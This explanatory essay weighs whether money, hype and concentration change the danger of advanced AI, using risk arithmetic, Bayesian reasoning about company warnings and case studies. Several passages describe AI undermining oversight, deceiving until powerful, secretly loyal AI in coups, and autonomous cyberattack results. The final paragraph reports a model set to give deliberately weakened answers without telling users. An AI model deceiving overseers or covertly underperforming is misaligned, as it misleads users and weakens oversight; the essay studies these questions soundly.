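# Do hype, investment and concentrated resources change how dangerous advanced AI is?

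## What would it mean for money or hype to change the size of the risk?

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, including research on AI itself. Some researchers, and some companies trying to build these systems, think the systems could cause a catastrophe on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Other researchers find this implausible, and some critics suspect that companies talk about the danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on AI, and the spending itself may make a catastrophe more likely by rushing the work or concentrating it in a few organizations.

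Advanced AI would probably grow out of today's leading systems, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls general-purpose AI. This software learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task, from writing code to summarising research. Developing a leading system takes data, skilled staff and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI models), and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Progress has been quick. The best models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, rose from 36 percent in 2023 to about 95 percent by 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025.

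Private companies do most of this work, and the panel traced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025 to them. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of that year's notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

People fear several quite different catastrophes from advanced AI. In one, loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain it only by making extreme sacrifices, or not at all. Bengio and colleagues explain that systems would need the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The tendency could arise by accident, because a system can learn the wrong goal in training. In one small experiment, researchers trained an AI agent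 to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Experts disagree widely about whether anything like this could end in disaster, largely because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

A person who wants to do harm can misuse an AI system even if the system has no faults. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

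A few people might also use AI to seize power. *AI-enabled coups*, by the research organisation Forethought, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. An AI workforce could be loyal to a single leader or have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a handful of people could have sole access to the strongest systems.

Nobody can put a well-founded number on any of this. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. The lack of a guarantee does not establish how likely such harm is. Percentages in this debate are mostly judgments, most useful for seeing how the parts of an argument fit together.

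### Total risk and conditional risk

"How dangerous is AI?" is really two questions, and at least one funder has asked them separately. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), announcing an essay contest for the philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how probable it is that someone develops AGI by 2043. They also asked how probable an existential catastrophe through loss of control would be, supposing that someone develops AGI by 2070. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. They meant by it, roughly, AI that can learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, quickly and at human cost or less.)

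The answer to their question about catastrophe is a conditional risk: the probability of catastrophe given that someone builds a system of a certain capability. Total risk is the probability of catastrophe by a given date. To a first approximation it is a product:

total risk = probability that someone builds the system by that date × conditional risk

The Future Fund, another philanthropic funder, published its own figures with a similar prize: a conditional risk of 15 percent, a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60 percent chance by 2100. Multiplying the conditional risk by each chance gives a total risk of about 3 percent by 2043 and 9 percent by 2100, and the threefold difference comes entirely from the date. The 15 percent strictly applied to AGI that arrives by 2070, so the figure for 2100 assumes that the same risk holds for later arrivals.

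Some invented numbers show what money could do to such a product. They are illustrative and estimate nothing.

| Illustrative case | Chance that someone builds the system | Conditional risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Investment makes the system likelier and changes nothing else | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Investment also brings haste | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Richer firms instead halve the conditional risk | 80% | 5% | 4% |

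In the last case, more money slightly lowers the total risk, even though it makes the dangerous system much more likely to exist. The total risk would stay at 5 percent if the conditional risk were 6.25 percent, since 80 percent of 6.25 percent is 5 percent. Showing that investment makes advanced AI more likely is therefore not enough to show that it raises total risk. One also has to know how much it raises or lowers the conditional risk.

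Total risk also depends on the date chosen. If somebody will eventually build advanced AI whatever investors do, then over a long enough period the chance that it gets built approaches 100 percent, and total risk approaches the conditional risk. Extra money then changes when people face the danger, but it changes the eventual size of the danger only if the timing or the spending affects the conditional risk. Anyone who thinks the world could decline to build such systems altogether has more reason to care about the chance that they get built. Multiplying that chance by the conditional risk also leaves out harm from weaker systems and dangers unrelated to AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that these unrelated dangers go on accumulating while the world waits.

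### Hazard: risk spread over time

A single percentage hides when the danger falls. Economists who model AI risk therefore work with a hazard: the rate, per month or per year, at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the hazard up over the whole dangerous period to get a cumulative hazard, H, and turns that into a probability, P:

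P = 1 − e^(−H)

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives e^(−H) as the probability of surviving the whole period, where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe of this sort can happen only once, so the hazard in the twelfth month counts only if no catastrophe happened in the first eleven.

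P is nearly equal to H when H is small, but falls further below it as H grows. Gan's main scenario uses a 75 percent probability of catastrophe between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and as an input to the scenario, not as an estimate. It corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving the hazard throughout that period lowers P from 75 to 50 percent, while halving a hazard of 1 percent a month lowers P over a year from about 11 to about 6 percent. Two people can therefore agree that a safety measure halves the hazard but disagree about how much it lowers P, because they start from different hazard levels.

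Hazard can also change over time, and in some models it depends directly on wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on growth and extinction, includes a case in which AI runs the world, nobody acts against the risk, and the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. Steady exponential growth then adds the same amount to the hazard every year. The expected time to extinction shrinks with the square root of the growth rate, so quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected time. But the link between wealth and danger is an assumption of the model, so the result isn't evidence that the link exists.

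Whether faster development adds danger depends on the kind of hazard. State hazard builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as running a model of a given capability, just as the chance of an asteroid strike builds up over the years. Step hazard comes from the advance, when a lab trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds up hazard over levels of capability instead of months, and shows that step hazard does not depend on speed for a given level of safety knowledge. Slower development exposes people to state hazard for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time to reduce both kinds. The definitions alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

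### Four routes from money to danger

Money and attention can change the product or P only indirectly, because neither is a term in those formulas. They could plausibly do this in four ways: by changing when the systems arrive, how much care goes into them, how many actors compete, or how well society can respond.

Most obviously, more capital can raise the chance that someone builds a given system by a given date. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a lab that cannot raise capital soon falls behind.

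Care covers testing, safety research, security and the willingness to hold a product back. Money buys more of all of these. It can also make care more expensive, because a lab that delays a release for further tests risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. Much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people outside the lab that made it. Economists call such a cost an externality.

Capital can fund new competitors, or it can let the leaders buy up the chips and shut others out. The number of competitors matters most in a race, where finishing first brings an advantage and each competitor gains by moving faster than it would alone. An extra entrant may make everyone hastier, and economists have built race models to work out when this happens. Fewer competitors might mean less haste, but exclusive access to the strongest systems is one of the conditions that Forethought links to coups.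 Having fewer competitors could therefore make a loss of control less likely but a seizure of power more likely.

Society's response includes laws, inspectors, emergency plans and the protection of ordinary infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Faster development therefore leaves less time to prepare. Public attention may help if it moves a legislature to act sooner. Money can pay for defences as well as lobbying. The UN panel's concerns about concentrated AI capacity include possible regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulators.

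When an advanced AI system arrives mainly affects the chance that someone has built it by a given date, while care, competition and society's response mainly affect the conditional risk, meaning the risk if the system is built.

### Hype, investment and concentration

Hype and investment are different causes, and either can occur without the other. Critics of the AI industry often treat them, along with power, as one thing, and in practice the three do tend to go together. *against credulous ai hype* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic published claims about a model that was not ready for release in order to build excitement before its first public sale of shares. If so, the hype was a way to attract investment.

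Hype is a claim about AI's power, good or bad, that goes beyond the evidence. Both a promise to cure every disease and a prophecy of doom can be hype. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a summit in New Delhi, "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence", SpaceDaily reported. A warning is hype only if it goes beyond the evidence, however alarming it is and whether or not the speaker profits from it.

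Investment is the money people put into building and running AI, including spending on chips, data centres, salaries and research. Both sober and inflated forecasts can attract it, and a government could spend heavily in secret.

Concentration means that a few organisations hold most of the capital, compute, talent or political influence in AI. The UN panel found that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. At some steps in the supply chain, a single company has 80 percent or more of the world market. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs the ones used for AI. More investment does not necessarily mean more concentration. Money spread over fifty new firms would reduce it, while a slump that bankrupted all but two firms would increase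 it even as total spending fell.

### Two claims that can both be true

The independence claim is that whether AI is dangerous does not depend on who says so or what they gain by saying it. The causal claim is that the money, attention and resources gathered around AI change how dangerous it turns out to be. Bengio came close to the causal claim in July 2026, in remarks published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency: "Concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests are largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI.

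The independence claim is about what counts as evidence of danger, and the causal claim is about what produces the danger. They are compatible, though they can sound opposed because one seems to dismiss money as irrelevant and the other to blame it. Suppose the conditional risk is 10 percent. An executive who quotes that figure to impress investors doesn't change the risk, but if the executive cuts the testing budget to please them, it may rise to 15 percent.

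Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned against building AI smarter than people, argue that executives' motives reveal very little about how smart machines would behave. They make this argument in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also recall telling Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that starting it seemed likely to increase the danger.

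One can also accept that money or hype adds some risk while doubting that it will lead to catastrophe. Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the labs carry on as they are. He allows that hopes of a share sale may have put pressure on OpenAI, but he now believes that commitment to futurist ideas drives more of the labs' irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, cutting off the money would remove only part of the cause of that behaviour.

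## Does a company's motive for warning of danger tell us whether the danger is real?

Anthropic sells AI models and warns people about them. Its *When AI builds itself* describes AI systems that could fully build their own successors. The company thinks this could do enormous good in science and healthcare, but might also increase the risk that people lose control of AI. A suspicious reader may take the warning for an advertisement, because a product would have to be very capable to be that dangerous.

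In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that executives may talk about danger to excite investors, or to look responsible in front of worried researchers and lawmakers. But they argue that the danger is equally real whether such talk makes money or loses it. Finding out how real it is requires asking about the technology, for example whether anyone can create an AI that would still behave in a friendly way after surpassing human intelligence. The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose interest in selling their book is not evidence against what they wrote in it.

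They do concede that an executive's chance to raise money by talking about danger is slight evidence about how far to trust the executive. This matters more than it may seem to, because most people cannot check a technical argument about how AI systems come to have goals and so have to decide whom to believe.

### When the origin of a claim is evidence

Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of someone who opposes smoking bans because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and researchers would have found that evidence even if the Nazi party had never existed.

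In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the philosopher Kevin Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not show that the position is wrong. If the position had instead cost her campaign donations, people might admire her courage, but her courage would not show that the position was right.

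The origin of a belief can still be good evidence of whether it is true. A person with normal eyesight who sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away, in daylight, is almost certainly right about the cat, because looking at nearby things is a reliable way to form beliefs. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an online essay on the same problem, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone who cannot work through all the possible continuations can still trust the computer's move, because they know how its program searches them.

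An unreliable origin counts against a claim much less than people tend to assume. A magic eight ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Learning that a friend got a belief from one shows that the belief has no support, but not that it is false. The origin would show that only if the method produced false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement calls such methods anti-reliable and thinks they are rare.

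So suspicion about motives has a legitimate but limited use. People sometimes argue that AI must be dangerous because so many of those who build it say so. This argument works only if the danger is the best explanation for what the builders say, and a critic can fairly reply that the wish to attract investors explains it better. If the critic is right, we lose one reason to believe in the danger, but arguments that don't rely on the builders' word are unaffected.

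When outsiders can check a company's reasoning, its motive hardly matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's argument about automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its model, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and level of detail. None of these objections depends on what Anthropic stood to gain. Anthropic's conclusion may still be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

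### How far a warning should move someone who cannot check it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a motive matters when one has only somebody's word to go on. Let p be the probability that a listener gives to serious danger before hearing a warning. Let a be the probability that the speaker would issue the warning if the danger were real, and b the probability that the speaker would issue it if the danger were not real. After the warning, the listener's probability should be:

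p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

Suppose that a listener puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 percent, and that a company would warn 60 percent of the time if it were real and 50 percent of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the company warns in 60 of those. It is not real in the other 900, and the company warns in 450 of those. The danger is therefore real in 60 of the 510 cases with a warning, or about 12 percent, so the warning barely raises the listener's estimate.

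The table applies the formula to other speakers. All the probabilities are invented, and the listener always starts at 10 percent.

| What the listener hears | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a company that gains a little by warning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12% |
| A warning against the speaker's own interest | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% |
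| A warning that is equally likely either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| A warning that companies give more often when the danger is not real | 0.4 | 0.5 | 8% |
| A dismissal from someone who profits from AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 8% |
| A dismissal against the speaker's own interest | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters. A profit motive weakens a warning because it makes the speaker likely to warn even when nothing is wrong, which raises b towards a. Once the two are equal, the warning is worthless as evidence and the listener's estimate of the danger stays at 10 percent. The listener has no reason to go lower, although people who say "they're only saying that to raise money" often talk as if the danger had been disproved.

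The ratio could be below one if companies with harmless products boast that those products are dangerous, while companies with truly dangerous products keep quiet so that the government does not shut them down. Warnings would then be anti-reliable in Klement's sense, but with the probabilities in the table, a warning would lower the listener's belief only from 10 to 8 percent.

A warning is much stronger evidence when it goes against the interests of the person giving it, so it matters who gives it. Yudkowsky and Soares point to academics, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers, and to people, themselves included, who gave warnings years before today's AI companies existed. The hope of raising money for those companies cannot explain the early warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and in 2023 guessed the chance that AI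 kills everyone at "maybe, like, 15 percent". Khan had no AI to sell, but her guess is evidence only if she would probably have guessed lower had the danger been smaller, and a competition regulator may have had few ways of telling the difference.

A listener can also easily count the same warning many times. If ten companies each gave the weak warning in the first row and had reached their views independently, the listener's belief should rise from 10 to about 41 percent. If all ten were addressing the same investors for the same reason, their warnings together should raise it little more than a single warning would. The same applies to ten academics who were all persuaded by one book.

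Anyone who discounts a company's warnings because it wants investment should discount its reassurances too, because it wants to avoid regulation. The same executive may have both motives. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but left it out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023.

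### Doubts about the technology itself

Distrusting AI executives is different from doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust the executives but still expect a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a researcher there, doubt there will be one, for reasons unrelated to anyone's motives. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it.

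Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations slowly reorganise around them. They think most of AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than it seems to. Electricity did little for factories for nearly 40 years, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but their use came to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

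Deployment is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool was using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to go slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep doing so.

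Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. Many safety researchers assume that very capable systems will end up powerful, so they try to give them the right goals, which is known as alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power. Engineers already know many ways to do this that don't require a person to approve every step. They can give a program access only to what it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit.

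Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system causes a disaster by pursuing something nobody intended, a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the risk from misalignment may turn out to be negligible, because a badly misaligned system would fail long before anyone trusted it with much. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

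One reply is that a clever system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem in which developers have advantages, because they can examine the inside of the system and use other AI to help detect deception.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position does not depend on AI progress stalling, though many readers have thought it does. Interest in their essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, on their newsletter, they called this strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly. They also admitted there that they are more likely to be wrong if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.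 In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said he takes the companies' plans for this seriously. But he denied that it would lead automatically to superintelligence, because many limits lie outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including slow diffusion and the claim that control is enough without alignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) covers many of the same points with another year of evidence. Its author also suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people, the author included, would like it to be true. Wishful thinking may well explain the essay's popularity, but it cannot show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, because it is one of Klement's examples of a method that is unreliable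 without being anti-reliable.

The argument from slow deployment applies to some dangers much better than others. Clinical trials would delay a cure for cancer, but attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about attackers in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Their case on misuse therefore rests on a separate argument about whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They want governments to strengthen the systems that attackers would target, such as hospitals and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that governments have done little of this so far, and that many such systems are at real risk.

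A similar difficulty arises when a laboratory uses its own models for AI research, because it has already deployed them where no hospital, regulator or cautious customer delays their use. If the most serious dangers begin there, slow adoption in the rest of the economy offers little protection. Safety then depends mainly on whether the laboratory's own controls work. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that they will, but this is a prediction about engineering that nobody has tested on systems much more capable than today's.

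If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the conditional risk of losing control of AI is low, and investment matters less to that danger. Suppose extra money raises the chance of advanced AI by some date from 40 to 80 percent. That adds 4 percentage points to total risk if the conditional risk is 10 percent, but only 0.4 if it is 1 percent. These figures are again invented, since Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give probabilities. Other dangers, such as misuse, inequality and the concentration of power, would matter more by comparison, and keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands might then do more harm than good. Their analysis excludes military AI, so even a reader who accepts all of it can't use it to judge that danger.

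### If the companies are exaggerating

If companies exaggerate what their systems can do, dangerous systems are probably further off than they appear, and total risk by any given date is lower. The Future Fund's figures implied a total risk of 3 percent by 2043. Someone who concluded that the industry was overselling its progress might halve their estimate of the chance of AGI by then, which would lower total risk to 1.5 percent. The risk conditional on AGI being built would stay the same, because exaggeration about today's products is not evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

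A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but only checking can show whether the claim is inflated. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) examined the announcement with three colleagues in their newsletter. The "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google did not say how many attempts the agents needed or whether they copied any of the many student operating systems available online, and it did not release the code or logs. But the group also thought it would be a mistake to dismiss such demonstrations as hype, because Google's experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck.

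Independent measurements also make it hard to believe that the progress is mostly hype. METR says the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures.

Epoch AI cautions that the speed-up it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and that progress may be slower elsewhere. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the tasks it sets for AI agents are much "cleaner" than real paid work, and that agents do worse on messier ones. Narayanan similarly said in the keynote that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and failing safely, improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points.

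These results leave room for doubt about how soon AI could run a hospital or a company, but less about programming and mathematics, which make up a large part of AI research. A sceptic who argues that dangerous systems are decades away therefore needs a better reason than the companies' habit of boasting.

### Claims about companies

Motives matter more directly when a claim is about the companies themselves. "Labs will cut their testing short to please investors" is a prediction about what people will do for money, so evidence about what they stand to gain bears on whether it is true. The independence claim doesn't rule out that evidence, because it applies to questions such as whether a friendly superintelligence is possible. A company's share price cannot change the answer to that question, but it may affect whether a lab waits for the answer before building a superintelligence.

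## Can boasts and warnings about AI themselves raise the danger?

Warning that AI might kill everyone can do harm even if the warning is true. If it persuades some people to invest in AI, advanced AI is likely to arrive sooner. Critics of the AI companies say the warnings do have this effect. They also say that talk of extinction distracts lawmakers from the harm the companies are doing now.

The charge that warnings about AI are themselves hype became common in May 2023, after the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'*, the linguist Emily Bender said the statement looked like a media stunt that painted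 the signatories' technology as "way more powerful and effective than it is". The next month, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, complained that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking the debate about regulation.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, believes most of the signatories meant what they said, but he explained in Undark how the industry might still gain from the warnings. Worrying about extinction costs companies little because it leads to white papers, workshops and some donations to laboratories, whereas dealing with biased systems, surveillance or lost jobs would cost them much more. The warnings also make the technology sound important. A business that hears about a machine powerful enough to end the world may conclude that it must not be left behind, and a government may conclude that it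 must not fall behind China.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decisions, published a harsher version. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He thinks AI executives have found a better trick, pointing to a much larger danger in the future. His evidence is mostly timing. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act when the open letters of 2023 appeared. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording about extinction and then praised the industry's voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril has no proof that the executives planned this together, and he thinks it more likely that they each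 saw how well the story worked.

The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) replied that such stories attract investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues more carefully that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product, because people will assume that a technology capable of ending civilisation can manage their email.

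### Do warnings bring in money?

Serazio's causal claim is plausible, but evidence for it is hard to find. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion in the year of the open letters. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, say there is no evidence that the warnings caused this growth. They offer the simpler explanation that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 excited investors and frightened other people at the same time.

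In *Ask Me Anything! How ChatGPT Got Hyped Into Being*, Bareis studied company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles up to August 2024. He identifies four building blocks of the hype, one of which is the pairing of apocalypse with a promised golden future. This is good evidence that investors heard warnings of doom, but it cannot show that the warnings led them to invest. Measuring that effect would require comparing the funding of labs that warn with that of similar labs that don't, or tracking share prices after unexpected warnings.

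A cruder check is to see who gives the warnings. If warnings were a dependable way to raise money, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been keen to give them, but most played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Elon Musk was the clear exception, though Sundar Pichai of Google did mention in one interview that humanity might lose control of the technology. Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out, so his lack of alarm evidently did not put investors off.

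This evidence counts against the idea that the whole industry promotes fear of doom for profit, but some young labs may have done so. Microsoft and Amazon already had enormous profits and did not need a dramatic story, whereas a young lab with no revenue had to convince investors and recruits that its work mattered more than anything else they could do.

The later behaviour of the two best-known founders fits this suspicion, though it also fits other explanations. In June 2015, while helping to set up OpenAI, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. A month later Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, some 14,000 words on how well things could go. Perhaps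 the two men no longer needed to raise alarm. Investors, lawyers and regulators may equally have pressed them to sound less frightening, or they may have become more hopeful as they watched the technology develop.

The sunnier tone had faded by April 2026. Amid a run of political violence over AI that included a firebombing, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Anthropic also issued warnings that month, while reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Public statements that shift like this are a poor guide to what the people making them believe, and an even poorer guide to what moves investors.

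### Do warnings keep regulators away?

The companies have resisted regulation. In May 2023, within days of signing the statement on extinction, Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor then vetoed.

But that bill was about catastrophic harm, and its supporters relied on the same warnings that are supposed to have protected the companies from legislation. The AI Act does not fit the theory well either. The version the EU adopted in 2024 kept its rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and added duties for developers of the most capable general models. At least one executive expected warnings to make legislation more likely. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz reports that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to ask him to tone down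 his talk of dangerous AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

### Mythos: caution or marketing?

Anthropic provided a test case for this dispute in April 2026, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reported that the company gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it held back a text generator called GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It published the full model nine months later, and many people remembered the episode as a false alarm.

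Nolan's sources gave her different but compatible explanations. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, thought the project was responsible and also excellent brand-building, because it would please the security chiefs who buy such products. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up, shared the worry about misuse but suspected that Anthropic also lacked the chips to serve such a large model to everyone.

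Whatever Anthropic's reasons for restricting the model, outsiders could test whether it was dangerous. The British government's AI Security Institute reported its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute had built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. However, the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-protected target. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026)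 reported that a month later a newer version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second simulated attack, which the first version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

So the warning was not hype, at least for weakly defended networks. Anthropic's reasons are still hard to determine. In June it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, and its head of product management told Fortune (2026) that the company now had more confidence in its safeguards. The new models also cost about half as much as the preview, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Because the safeguards and the lower computing costs arrived together, the timing fits Whaling's explanation as well as Anthropic's.

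Anthropic had set Fable 5 to give deliberately weakened answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI, without telling the user. It disclosed this in a single paragraph of a 319-page document. A company that wanted publicity for its caution would hardly have put it there, and researchers and developers were already furious when Fortune reported on the paragraph. But the people most affected were trying to build competing models, so the measure could protect Anthropic's lead as well as slow a dangerous kind of research.

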